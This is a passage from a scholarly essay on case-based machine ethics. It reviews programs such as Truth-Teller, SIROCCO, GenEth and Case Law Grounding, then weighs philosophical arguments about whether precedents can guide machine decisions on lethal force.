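Two of the program's texts scored higher on all three measures than the weaker human text. In a second test, the ethicists graded five comparisons of Victor with other people as a set and gave scores between 6.7 and 7.0.

Two human texts are too few for a reliable comparison, and they did not cover the same pairs of cases as the program's texts, as McLaren and Ashley acknowledged. One of the five ethicists was Strong, who may have been an unusually friendly or unusually strict judge. Several ethicists complained that the program's texts never covered what would follow if the facts were different. Some also objected to its broader matches, such as treating higher professional status and more money as the same kind of benefit.

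The ethicists had instructions to mark the texts like short answers by undergraduates, and by that standard the program did fairly well. But it relied heavily on case descriptions written by humans. One description already listed the client's right to know about his lawyer's inexperience, which is most of the moral insight in that case.

### SIROCCO and the engineers' board

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, did retrieve cases. It used opinions on ethical questions published by a board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, which cites the society's code and its own earlier cases. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) started from the problem that the principles in such a code are too abstract to apply by deduction. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts. McLaren stored these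 links from a large set of cases and used them to predict which principles and past cases would be relevant to a new one.

A user had to write the new case in a restricted language that McLaren designed, and the stored cases used an extended version of it. SIROCCO then returned the parts of the code and the earlier cases that seemed relevant, but the user had to do the analysis.

McLaren compared SIROCCO with a copy that lacked the stored links and found that the links improved its predictions. SIROCCO also did better than a program that searched the full text of the cases when it used both the links and the board's citations. This test is better than grading essays because experts had linked the principles to the facts in their ordinary work. But experts can overlook a relevant case, and a program that found it would then lose marks.

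A similar program for checkpoint shootings would need a review board that cited its earlier rulings and explained which facts made each rule relevant. The popes' condemnations of the casuists would have provided very little information of this kind.

### Programs that learned from verdicts

Michael and Susan Anderson's GenEth (2014) derived a principle from judged cases. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* that, to represent a dilemma in GenEth, ethicists first name the features that matter, such as harm or benefit, each with a duty to increase or reduce it. They then give each possible action a whole number for how far it satisfies or violates each duty.

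Suppose ethicists apply this to a slow car at the checkpoint, with one duty to spare the driver and another to protect the soldiers. They might score waiting at +2 for the driver and −1 for the soldiers, and firing at −2 and +1. Waiting is then better by 4 on the first duty and worse by 2 on the second. If the ethicists say waiting is right, GenEth stores that verdict with the two differences. It then searches for a general principle that fits all the stored verdicts and applies it to new dilemmas, so it no longer has to find the most similar case.

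The Andersons tested GenEth's principles by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medical treatment and assisted driving. The ethicists chose the same answer as the program 123 of 140 times, or about 88 percent. That is a good result, but the Andersons held that machines should not act on their own where there is no consensus on what is right. The experts who judged the attack on the headquarters disagreed so widely that this condition would prevent machines from making most decisions about proportionality on their own.

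In 2008, Morteza Dehghani, Kenneth Forbus and colleagues presented MoralDM, a program that modelled how people decide, well or badly. It translated dilemmas from psychology experiments into logic and checked whether an action would violate a "sacred value", one that most people refuse to give up for a better outcome. If no such value was involved, it chose the option with the best outcome. It could also compare a dilemma with cases it had already solved. Some of the dilemmas involved killing one person to save several. An answer counted as right if it matched what most participants in the experiments had said.

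MoralDM compared each new dilemma with every stored case, which would become impractical in a large library. In 2015 Joseph Blass and Forbus gave it a faster retrieval method and compared a library of individual examples with one of generalisations, which the program made by merging similar examples and keeping what they shared. Blass and Forbus reported better decisions with the generalisations. This fits Gick and Holyoak's result with students who had compared two stories. But a generalisation tends to lose a detail that appears in only one case, such as the gunfire behind the fourth car.

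Marcello Guarini's 2006 experiment came closest to the subject of lethal force. He trained neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical connections, on short descriptions of cases in which someone killed a person or let a person die. Each description also included who acted and his motive or the consequences. Guarini labelled the cases acceptable or unacceptable, then checked how the networks classified cases they had not seen.

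Guarini used a neural network to examine the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that people can judge cases without relying on moral principles. The network learned to classify some new cases without being given a principle. But Guarini concluded that principles best explain how people reclassify a case when they come to think they judged it wrongly. This counts against relying on stored verdicts alone, because a library of cases about killing will eventually need correcting.

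### How well did researchers test these programs?

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems designed to take ethics into account. More than half had no reported evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. About three in four needed a person to prepare the input in some way. The field had no shared benchmarks and no agreement on what the correct output would be. Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and GenEth were unusually well tested for this field.

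A few of the 48 systems were meant for weapons or other military decisions, but none of these worked by retrieving precedents. Ronald Arkin's 2007 design, which he illustrated with example scenarios, has an "ethical governor" that blocks a robot from firing if the shot would break the laws of war or its rules of engagement. Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor proposed a logic for lethal robots in which a human's instructions have the status of divine commands. This settles who has authority but leaves the human to work out what to command.

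A military model by Reed and his colleagues did use human judgments. It balanced harm to civilians, military necessity, proportionality and the prospect of success. The researchers used a scenario to adjust the weight of each factor, and also surveyed experts and non-experts. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that rule-based systems trained on the human data performed as well as human experts. This is impressive if the experts agreed with each other, but if they were as divided as the academics were about the headquarters, a program could match them and still be of little use to a commander.

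### Writing new cases with a language model

Language models can process cases written in ordinary English, so designers no longer have to translate each one into a special notation. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed using language models to help build a library of cases that would guide AI systems. Using legal advice as their example, they collected 33 questions that someone might ask a chatbot, many from an online forum, and held six workshops with 20 legal experts, two of whom were law students.

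One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts named the features that would affect how a chatbot should answer, including where the company operates, whether any players are children, and whether the game's advertisers also collect data. The researchers asked GPT-4 to vary the last of these, and it wrote three new versions of the question. In one the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data separately, and in the third they share it with the owner.

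Members of the public would then rate possible answers, from a refusal to specific legal information, for appropriateness and likely harm. They could also correct the invented cases. Feng and colleagues described this process but did not measure whether a chatbot using the library gave better advice.

The method would be useful for training soldiers, because an instructor could turn the baker's case into dozens of variations in an afternoon. However, GPT-4 varied only the features that experts had named. If no expert thought of gunfire behind the car, the library might not include a driver fleeing for his life, even if it had a hundred versions of the checkpoint case.

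Feng and colleagues also suggested that cases on which people have no firm view may make poor precedents. Leaving out such cases is reasonable for a chatbot's guidelines, but in a library of proportionality cases it would remove the attacks that commanders find hardest to judge.

### Precedents for online comments

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested whether precedents help people and language models make the decisions that a particular group would make. Some participants judged whether a Reddit comment should be removed. Others rated the toxicity of a social media post from 1 to 5. Neither task involves lethal force, but the experiment is a rare direct comparison of cases with rules.

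For each new comment, a program retrieved the 15 earlier ones closest to it in meaning. It compared comments by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns so that similar texts get similar numbers. A person or a language model then marked which of the 15 were precedents for the new case, and the program worked out a verdict from the verdicts on those precedents. For comparison, other participants and models judged the same kinds of comment with written guidelines instead of cases.

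The study had 35 participants from three Reddit communities and 60 from a paid survey site. Chen and Zhang counted a decision as accurate if it matched the one on record for that group. The table gives the percentage-point gain in accuracy from using precedents instead of rules.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
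| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The gains in the first four rows are statistically significant, though barely so for the people in the Coronavirus group. The gains in the last row could easily be due to chance. AmItheAsshole is a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and Chen and Zhang suspect that its leniency towards ambiguous comments limited how much precedents could help.

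The participants who chose precedents also gave their own verdicts, which did not have to follow those precedents. In four of the five groups, these verdicts were not detectably more accurate than those of people using rules, so the benefit appeared only when the chosen precedents were binding. The exception was again AmItheAsshole, where participants' own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on rules.

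This is probably the best experimental evidence so far for the storage view. Language models chose the precedents without human help, and their decisions matched the group's own decisions better than decisions based on its written rules did. In most groups, people also did better when they had to follow the cases than when they used their own judgment.

But the experiment counted a decision as right if it agreed with what the group had already decided, which favoured past judgments. A program that scored well on this test could have predicted Escobar's opinions on killing for a slap without flagging them as wrong. Chen and Zhang also shuffled each set of comments before dividing it into precedents and test cases, so both came from the same period. The experiment therefore did not show how the method would handle a new kind of comment.

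The instructions also did not separate an earlier case's relevance from its verdict. They defined a precedent as an earlier case that supports a similar decision in the new one, and the language model saw the verdict in each earlier case. A participant who already wanted to remove a comment therefore had a reason to call earlier removals relevant. A better test of relevance would hide the earlier verdicts until the participant had chosen which cases were relevant.

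### Returning to the engineers

A more recent program also uses the engineers' board's cases. *ProEthica* (2026) describes how a language model reads an opinion and extracts nine types of component, including people's roles, obligations, actions and constraints. This replaces much of the coding that SIROCCO's users did by hand. The program can then search for earlier cases that share principles, for example, and users can see which components made two cases look similar.

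The developers report that this method found more of the precedents the board had cited than a search based on text embeddings alone. Evaluators with engineering training also found the program's analyses helpful. These early results are encouraging, especially because the comparison resembles McLaren's test of SIROCCO. But the designers chose the nine types, people review additions to the shared vocabulary, and the board had already decided the cases. According to *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, the program is meant to help professionals decide, not to replace their judgment.

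An ethics board's opinion leaves out whatever the board thought irrelevant, but incident reports and radio logs are much messier. In 2025, researchers tested six leading language models on moral stories. On standard short dilemmas, the models generally did better than non-expert people at tasks such as identifying the morally relevant features. When the researchers mixed those features in with irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people.

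Models have improved quickly since then, and newer ones may do better, but the result still suggests a way to test a program for military use. Its designers should give it the raw report of the checkpoint shooting, including details such as the weather, the radio traffic and what the soldier ate, and check whether it picks out the language on the sign.

### What happens when GRACE has no answer

GRACE, the design with a Moral Advisor, has not yet been fully evaluated, but Jahn and colleagues use an example to show how it would learn. A patient tells an AI therapist that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The system has a rule to protect private data, including his location, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. GRACE adds this as a new reason and ranks it above privacy.

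The patient then sends a similar message but asks the therapist not to intervene. The system also has a reason to respect a patient's wishes, but nobody has yet ranked that reason against the one for reporting a danger. GRACE therefore treats both actions as permissible and passes the choice to the part of the system that pursues its goals.

This is a questionable way to handle a moral conflict, since it gives the hardest cases to the component that the design was supposed to restrain. Canavotto and Horty's approach would allow a program to send such a case to a reviewer. The example also shows that the advisor may correct the system only after it has made a mistake. A therapist's software might be able to recover from its mistake, but a correction would come too late for a driver shot at a checkpoint.

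### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its In the Moment programme in March 2022. The programme concerns medical triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first, and not the use of weapons. DARPA chose situations in which experienced people disagree and no answer is clearly correct. Researchers describe a human decision-maker by attributes such as willingness to take risks, then try to make an algorithm decide as that person would.

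DARPA planned to show triage professionals sets of decisions and ask which decision-maker they would trust with the job. The professionals would not know whether each set came from a person, an algorithm matched to a person, or an unmatched algorithm. This is a good way to test a program when there is no answer key, though people sometimes trust decision-makers they shouldn't.

Published results cover earlier steps. In 2024, researchers from the software company Kitware and its partners released 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert (the idea that some people deserve help more than others). They showed that describing an attribute in a prompt could steer several openly available language models towards it. Another team built a case-based program, the Trustworthy Algorithmic Delegate, that uses stored triage decisions to imitate a chosen decision-maker.

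An algorithm that closely matches a medic's decisions will copy his bad judgments along with his good ones. If the medic tends to treat his own side's wounded first, whatever their injuries, a perfectly matched algorithm will do the same. Someone has to choose which medic to copy, and that takes the kind of judgment the algorithm was meant to supply.

DARPA's other programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), may bear more directly on lethal force. It began awarding contracts in 2024. The contractors are looking for ways to measure how ethically difficult a proposed military use of autonomy would be and how ready a system is for it, rather than building weapons. One of them, CoVar, planned to represent a scenario and the commander's intent as a network of linked facts, then use the network to calculate a rating of the scenario's ethical difficulty. No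 test results from the programme appear to be public yet.

A reliable measure of difficulty would be useful even to someone who doubts that a machine should judge such cases, because it could flag the ones that need a person. But the contractors need independent evidence of which cases are hard. They could use disagreement among experts, although this would miss cases that experts wrongly find easy, as some casuists did with killing to prevent an affront.

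### What people still supplied

| System | Subject | Who chose the features? | What counted as success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Telling the truth | The designers | Good grades from five ethicists |
| SIROCCO | Engineering ethics | The designer | Predicting the principles and cases that experts had cited |
| Guarini's networks | Killing and letting die | Guarini | Matching non-experts' verdicts |
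| MoralDM | Dilemmas from psychology, some about killing | The designers | Matching participants' answers |
| GenEth | Medical care, driving and similar tasks | Ethicists | Matching five ethicists |
| Case Law Grounding | Online comments | Nobody listed any | Matching the group's recorded decisions |
| In the Moment | Medical triage | The researchers | Matching a chosen decision-maker |

Case-based moral reasoning systems have come to need less human input. A person once had to write Victor's dilemma in a special notation, but a language model can now read it without that translation. In Case Law Grounding, nobody had to list the features in advance, and a model could also choose the precedents.

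In all of these tests, however, success meant matching people's verdicts. That standard causes little trouble for online comments, because a community can decide what to allow on its own site, and a moderator can restore a comment that a program wrongly removed. It is harder to justify for decisions to kill. A program that matched American officers' judgments about the headquarters would tend to disagree with one that matched Israeli officers' judgments, and neither program's score would show which officers were right.

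## Who or what decides that a precedent is relevant?

When a language model chose the precedents for online comments, Chen and Zhang could check the results against each group's recorded decisions. A board reviewing a new kind of shooting has no such record. Its members must decide which earlier shootings are relevant, and according to a well-known argument, no collection of cases or rules can settle that for them. The practice view relies heavily on this argument.

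1. Any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others.
2. Nothing in an earlier case settles which of those likenesses should count in a later one.
3. A rule about relevance can narrow the choice, but the rule needs interpreting before anyone can apply it to the new case.
4. A further rule for interpreting the first one needs interpreting in turn.
5. At some point, therefore, someone or something must judge that a case is relevant without a rule that settles the matter.

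### Why resemblance does not settle relevance

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the idea that things are simply alike or unlike in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", an essay from the early 1970s published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). His example was luggage at an airport. A bystander notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

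Counting shared properties does not identify the closest precedent either, if every possible grouping of cases counts as a property. Among three shootings (the baker's, the gunman's and tonight's driver's), any two belong together in exactly two groups, the pair itself and the full set of three. In a library of *n* cases, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² groups, or 256 in a library of ten, so no pair is closer than another by this measure.

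Some philosophers reply that this treats absurd groupings as real, when blue is more like purple than like yellow however many odd properties someone invents. They seem to be right, but a real resemblance can still be morally unimportant. Two drivers may match in age, speed and distance from the barrier, yet differ morally because only one of them could read the sign.

Goodman's best-known puzzle supports the second step. Suppose boards have always cleared soldiers who fired at cars accelerating towards them. Those verdicts fit the rule that a soldier may fire at an accelerating car, but they fit equally well with the rule that he may fire at an accelerating car until the end of 2030 and at any car after that. Nobody would take the second rule seriously, but the verdicts do not exclude it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that to learn from past instances,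 people must already distinguish the descriptions they can project onto new instances from those they cannot.

A more ordinary example comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose work Nicholas Caputo (2026) discusses in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. A father takes off his hat as he enters a church, to show his son how to behave. The boy can see what his father does, but not which parts to copy. Perhaps it matters which hand his father uses, how slowly he moves, or where he puts the hat.

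Richard Miller, in *Narrative and Casuistry* (1994), calls paradigm cases more or less self-interpreting. He is right about the verdict, since almost anyone can see that the soldier may fire at the gunman. But people who agree on a paradigm can still disagree about which other cases it covers, as the casuists did when they argued from killing in self-defence to killing by a gentleman who had been insulted.

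A board might try to write a rule for when a case is relevant, for instance that the baker's shooting is relevant whenever the driver had no fair chance to understand the order to stop. But if the next driver had his radio on, someone still has to decide whether he had a fair chance, and a definition of "fair chance" would contain more words to argue about. Hart held that rules of interpretation cannot "provide for their own interpretation".

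Some rules seem to need no interpreting. Kevin Schieman's *LAWS and the Law* (2024), a study of whether weapons could follow the laws of war, gives the example of instructing a simple computer to write 0 and move the tape right if the value is 1, which the machine just carries out. The chain of interpretations can stop at such an instruction, but only after somebody has translated "fair chance" into values the machine can read. The commander's rule about the 50-metre line works in much the same way, because he made the judgment before he knew who would be in the car.

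Most cases are not in doubt. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and that people argue mainly about the edges. On an ordinary night at the checkpoint, nobody needs a theory of relevance. But someone must recognise that the night is ordinary. The letters in a description are not enough to show this, because the driver fleeing gunfire had exactly the same letters as the precedent.

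### Rules for virtue and reasons that change sides

The philosopher John McDowell took the argument further in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), using an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to write the series 2, 4, 6 and so on does well up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His teacher can repeat the rule and the earlier examples, but the pupil thinks he has followed both. Teachers and pupils normally agree because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and no further rule supplies that sense.

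McDowell argued that if even arithmetic depends on this, virtue surely does too. A kind person who tried to write down everything kindness requires would eventually find a case where following her own code mechanically seemed wrong to her. Her kindness is a sensitivity to situations, which McDowell, like Aristotle, compared to perception.

McDowell's argument is an appeal to experience more than a proof. Most people have seen a rule give the wrong result, but that does not show that a much longer code would do so often enough to matter. The argument is also a stronger objection to rulebooks than to machines, because a language model does not work from a list of moral rules either and might acquire a sensitivity that nobody can write down.

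McDowell's defenders can answer that people agree on how to apply a concept to new cases because they share a way of life, including what they find cruel, funny or frightening. Caputo thinks that language models take part in such a life when they deal with law, because they learn the meanings of words from public use. This is plausible for legal writing, since so much of the practice consists of texts, but less obviously true of the checkpoint, where the soldier and the driver share, among other things, a fear of dying.

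Jonathan Dancy, whose scepticism about moral principles Guarini tested with neural networks, held that a feature that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who knows he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

Surrender is an example from the use of lethal force. An enemy fighter steps out of a house with his hands up. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so raised hands are a strong reason to hold fire. In the next village, fighters have twice raised their hands to draw soldiers into the open and then shot them, a trick the protocol prohibits as perfidy. When a third fighter there comes out the same way while another man moves behind the wall, his raised hands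 are a reason to expect an ambush. Shooting him would still be unlawful if he really is surrendering, and the soldier may do best to stay behind cover and order him forward. But if a case library recorded raised hands as always counting against danger, a soldier who relied on it could be killed.

Dancy's critics say that he has picked the wrong feature. In their view, genuine surrender always counts against firing, and raised hands are only evidence of it. The critics are probably right about this example, but the designer of a case library still has to choose which features to store. She could store features that a camera can detect, such as raised hands, but these may count against firing in one case and for it in another. If she instead stores features that always count the same way, such as genuine surrender, someone has to judge whether they are present.

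### Is there a theory hidden in the comparison?

In *Principles and Particularity* (1994), John Arras, a philosopher who advised doctors at a hospital in the Bronx, mocked the idea that a casuist can see what matters in a case by "immaculate perception". He argued that the casuist needs "norms, whether implicit or explicit, of moral relevance" to place a case in one line of precedents rather than another. For example, a reviewer who classifies a checkpoint shooting as self-defence rather than policing has already taken a view of what soldiers owe to strangers. A later version of Arras's critique, *Getting Down to Cases*, adds that casuists have trouble saying which cases are morally significant.

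Arras showed how early this choice happens by describing one hospital patient twice. In the short version, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his room to wander the corridors, where he might infect other people. The question seems to be whether the staff may lock him in, so a reader would naturally look for precedents on quarantine.

In the long version, the room was very cold and the hospital was short of blankets. The staff had promised the man a television and a telephone, and he went looking for them when neither arrived. Nurses took his clothes, and a guard cuffed his hands and feet to the bed. The doctor in charge, who was pregnant and had no protective mask, had never seen or spoken to him. He refused one drug as a painful injection but accepted it through a drip. About a week after he was admitted, the hospital moved him to a warmer room with a television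 and a working phone.

The danger of infection is the same in both versions, but in the longer one, precedents about mistreating patients and about what hospitals owe their staff are also relevant. Someone who searched a library with the short version would never find them. The same can happen with military reports. If the soldier's unit writes that a "non-compliant driver" approached the barrier, a retrieval program will return cases about other non-compliant drivers, and the language on the sign may never come up.

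Jonsen largely accepted the charge of hidden theory. In 1995 he wrote that principles come up in any serious moral discussion, and that they are embedded in cases, usually as maxims. Arras also wanted casuists to carry on, but by adjusting principles and verdicts to each other until they fit, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. So his objection defeats only a radical casuistry that claims to do without principles. It does more damage to the storage view, because a library that keeps the verdicts without the outlook people used to sort them has lost part of what made them useful.

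### Is there any check on the casuist?

Tom Tomlinson, another American medical ethicist, complained in 1994 that casuistry delivers much less than its advocates suppose. One difficulty is that the method has no independent check. If two casuists disagree about which paradigm a new case resembles, neither can use the method to prove the other wrong.

Carson Strong replied in 1999 by defending the procedure behind Truth-Teller, with a paradigm for each possible answer. He thought this version of casuistry could survive all the main objections. Miller describes a comparison of this kind from 1938, when Henry Davis, a Catholic moral theologian, asked whether surgeons may remove a woman's fallopian tube when an embryo has lodged in it. Catholic teaching forbade crushing a child's skull during birth to save the mother. It allowed surgeons to remove a cancerous womb from a pregnant woman, because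 the surgeons foresee the fetus's death but do not intend it. The operation on the tube resembled both. Davis consulted doctors who knew the operation and decided it was more like removing the womb.

Strong's procedure is an improvement because it requires the casuist to consider the best rival comparison. A board that had to compare every checkpoint shooting with both the gunman's case and the baker's would find it harder to let its judgments drift. But the board still has to choose the two paradigms and decide which differences matter. Davis's conclusion depends on the doctrine of double effect, and someone who rejects that doctrine will see little difference between his two paradigms.

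In 2015 the philosopher Norbert Paulo offered a different reply, based on the common law. He argued that a casuist should follow an established paradigm unless she can distinguish it or has grounds to overrule it, and that she should lay out her analogy in explicit steps. This answers the complaint that casuists never explain how they get from one case to the next. It also puts the burden of argument on anyone who wants to depart from the paradigm. But a higher court may correct a trial judge who distinguishes a precedent badly, while a hospital ethicist or an army reviewer may have no superior who checks their reasoning.

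Arras raised a related worry about "bad coherence", in which a long line of cases fits together well but leads to the wrong conclusions. Tom Beauchamp, a leading defender of principles in medical ethics, thought that principles would correct such a line. Arras doubted it, because people form their principles largely from their judgments about cases, so both can contain the same mistakes. He gave the example of the ancient Greeks, who found slavery perfectly natural.

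### Does casuistry need a shared morality?

Kevin Wildes, then a Jesuit, objected in 1993 that Jonsen and Toulmin had taken casuistry out of the setting that made it work. Confessors and penitents shared a faith and recognised the same authorities. Wildes argued that a society without this common ground has no shared paradigm cases to start from and nobody with the authority to settle a hard case for everyone else.

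Strong rejected this objection too, and Jonsen and Toulmin could point to the agreement on their own commission. The law of war also has a wider community behind it than Wildes's argument suggests. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, and officers who disagree about much else agree that nobody may shoot prisoners. Wildes's point is stronger for cases in the middle of the scale. American and Israeli officers are bound by the same conventions, but they gave different answers about how many civilians an attack on a headquarters may kill.

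Arras asked who counts as "we" when casuists appeal to what we all accept. He suggested that the professionals involved should not be the only people who describe a case, and that others should contribute, such as social workers who knew what life was like for patients like the man with tuberculosis. Miller doubted that including more people would be enough, because outsiders often have to adopt the professionals' vocabulary to be heard. For example, a driver's widow who asks the board whether the soldier "followed escalation procedures" has already accepted the army's account of what is relevant.

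### Agreement without a theory

The American law professor Cass Sunstein accepted much of the problem but still defended reasoning from cases. In a passage that Caputo quotes, he wrote that everything is similar "in infinite ways to everything else", so anyone who reasons by analogy needs some account of which similarities matter. He thought a modest account would be enough. People with very different moral theories can often agree on the result in a case and on a narrow reason for it, which Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement.

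The narrow reason matters because the eleven reviewers' verdict on the baker's shooting gave no guidance on its own about the next driver. If they also agree that a driver must have a fair chance to understand the order, a Catholic, a utilitarian and an army lawyer can all use the case without saying what ultimately makes killing wrong. This will work until someone has to decide what counts as a fair chance, because that decision may depend on the theories they left out.

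Sunstein also argued that broad principles are more dangerous than narrow ones. His example was *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman whom officials called feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the nation may call on its best citizens to give their lives, and that a principle broad enough to support compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting her fallopian tubes. On Sunstein's account, Holmes relied on a very general idea of public welfare and never tested it against the narrower principles that might explain why conscription and vaccination are acceptable. This criticism of Holmes is fair, but it is less clearly a defence of analogy, since another judge could have gone just as wrong by treating sterilisation as similar to vaccination.

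In later work, Sunstein conceded that analogy requires some judgment about which principle is better. He concluded from this in 2001 that computers could find cases but could not reason by analogy, because they could not identify the principle that links or separates two cases. He presented this as a limit of the technology of the time. It now looks dated because language models readily state such principles, though stating a principle does not show that it is the right one.

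### Caputo's case for using principles and examples together

Caputo, a researcher in Oxford, sees the same difficulty in two ways of controlling how language models behave. In Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic developed, designers train a model on a written list of principles. Feng, Chen and their colleagues propose giving the model judged cases instead. Caputo argues that each method lacks what the other provides.

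A general principle leaves too much open to interpretation. Anthropic's researchers tried training a model with little more than an instruction to do what is good for humanity. The model became quite good at recognising harmful answers, though more specific principles gave better control over particular kinds of behaviour. The researchers warned that a model given such a general principle interprets it in its own way, and that this interpretation will depend on its training data and may vary with language and period. The principle was still useful, but nobody could say in advance how the model would interpret it in a new situation.

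Past cases don't determine which similarities should carry over to new ones. Caputo thinks a model could learn this from examples only if they covered almost every possible case, which is not feasible. In the existing method, experts name the features that matter. Caputo objects that this builds in the experts' biases and excludes groups who would have named different features.

Under his proposal, members of the public would first discuss and choose principles. A language model would then write borderline cases for each principle, and people would decide those cases and give their reasons. When a case involved several principles, people who had chosen different principles would judge it. If they still agreed on the outcome, as in one of Sunstein's agreements, the case would become a fixed point. Designers would add higher-order principles to settle conflicts, such as one giving majority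 opinion less weight when someone's basic rights are at stake.

Caputo presents combining principles with cases as an idea that needs experiments, and he has since begun working with the researchers who proposed the case method. The combination makes good sense because a principle directs people's attention to certain features of a case, and the cases limit what people can plausibly take the principle to mean. Children learn words such as "fair" in roughly this way. The argument from relevance still applies, because a new case may fall outside the settled examples of every principle in the collection, and someone or something must then extend one of the principles to cover it.

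Replacing the experts with the public would also be harder to defend for lethal force than for chatbots. In the experiment on the headquarters and the air base, members of the American public were less willing than officers to call either target legitimate. They may have misunderstood what an air base is for, or they may have had doubts that officers had learned to ignore. Neither group included people living near the targets.

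### Must the judgment be human?

The practice view depends on the claims that the judgment used in applying precedents must be human and that people must keep exercising it on real decisions. Neither claim follows from the five steps, even if they are sound and using precedents always takes judgment.

Machines can learn some skills from examples even when nobody can codify them. Programs recognise faces well, for instance, though nobody can write down the rules people use to do it. Schieman, who teaches at West Point, thinks that following the laws of war is much harder for machines than enthusiasts assume, because the relevant rules differ in kind and in how specific they are, and soldiers grasp many of these differences without being able to explain them. But he does not call the difficulties insurmountable, and treats whether machines can overcome them as a question for research.

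Human judgment about relevance is not especially trustworthy either. The defendant's nationality and manner apparently influenced the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment, though neither had any bearing on his guilt. Schieman reports that the roboticist Ronald Arkin favors autonomous weapons partly because they would not feel fear, anger or frustration. Schieman answers that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires of them, whereas machines have so far generally lacked this understanding. He is right that this understanding is an achievement, but it does not stop those soldiers from killing people unlawfully.

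One of Arras's examples suggests how people and machines might divide the work. Doctors in an intensive care unit were arguing over a family's request to wind down a patient's treatment. Some favoured it, while others thought the unit existed to treat patients aggressively. Arras's colleague Nancy Dubler suggested that the case was really about how to offer hospice care inside an intensive care unit, and both sides welcomed this as a way to settle the dispute. Arras thought that no rule governs the skill of reframing a case like this, which comes from experience, imagination and good judgment.

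A language model might have made the same suggestion, perhaps among twenty worse ones. The doctors would still have had to pick it out, but recognising a good comparison is often easier than thinking of it, as Gick and Holyoak's students found once they had their hint. If so, a machine could propose precedents and people could choose among them. This would fit the practice view, but people who see only the machine's suggestions may not notice that the best precedent is missing.

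### Must people judge live decisions?

Several people who judged cases well never made the kinds of decisions they judged. Barak set limits on targeted killing as a judge, and Walzer was not a soldier when he explained what Frank Richards owed the family in the cellar. Davis was a theologian, not a surgeon. Their work suggests that people can learn which features of a case matter by studying what others have done.

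But all three relied on people who had been closer to events. Walzer needed Richards's memoir, and Davis consulted doctors. A defender of the storage view can say that libraries keep such testimony once someone has written it down. Those who hold the practice view can reply that Davis could question the doctors, while a reader of Richards's memoir has only what it contains.

The practice view also counts reviewers and advisers as practitioners, so not every practitioner has to fire a weapon. If machines fired all the weapons and boards of people judged every shooting afterwards, there would still be practitioners. To show that this would not be enough, a defender of the practice view has to say what people, or people close to the action, contribute besides the ability to recognize similar cases. There are three main candidates.

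Somebody should have to answer for a killing. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon chooses to kill, because its designers and commander could not have predicted the choice and punishing a machine makes no sense. On this argument, a person must decide which precedents apply so that someone can be held responsible.

Responsibility does not have to lie with whoever makes the comparison. A commander who sends out a badly trained patrol can be to blame for what it does, and the same could be true of a commander who switches on a weapon he has reason to distrust. Human involvement also guarantees less accountability than the argument assumes, since people made the decisions at Kunduz and none of them faced a criminal trial. Even if justice to the dead and their families requires a human decision-maker who can be held accountable,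 that does not show that a human would pick better precedents, which is what the practice view claims.

Aristotle held that practical wisdom depends on experience, and a person who has lived with the results of a decision may learn which features matter in a way that no report conveys. Richards knew why it was worth shouting twice into a silent cellar because he had watched a young woman come up the steps.

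A defender of the storage view can answer that the record can include consequences. One soldier sees a few shootings in his life, while a library could hold the results of thousands, including what happened to the families. Soldiers often never learn whether the driver was a bomber. Vivid experience can also mislead them, and a guard whose friends died in a car bomb that morning may be too quick to take other drivers for bombers. The library has the advantage in number of cases, but its records may still omit consequences that matter, because an investigator writes down the ones he already thinks important. The practice view probably depends most on whether experience improves judgment about relevance, which is a factual question.

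When existing cases leave a question open, whoever decides it makes law for later cases. In *Barnes*, the Supreme Court left open whether it matters that an officer created the danger himself. A language model might well predict correctly how the justices would answer, but no court would have to follow its prediction. On this view, an open question about whom soldiers may kill must be decided by someone with the authority to do so.

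People can delegate the entitlement to decide, though. Legislatures already make the decisions of agencies and tribunals binding, and a state could do the same for a program's rulings, at least until somebody appealed. Authority also depends little on experience. The popes who overruled the casuists had never had to decide whether to draw a sword over a slap, and most members of Congress have never stood guard at a checkpoint.

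A state that delegated the power to make precedents would still want to be able to take it back when the precedents were bad, so someone would have to notice that they were. Legislators and judges can overrule a program without having been soldiers, but someone would usually have to tell them that a ruling that looked sound had gone wrong in practice.

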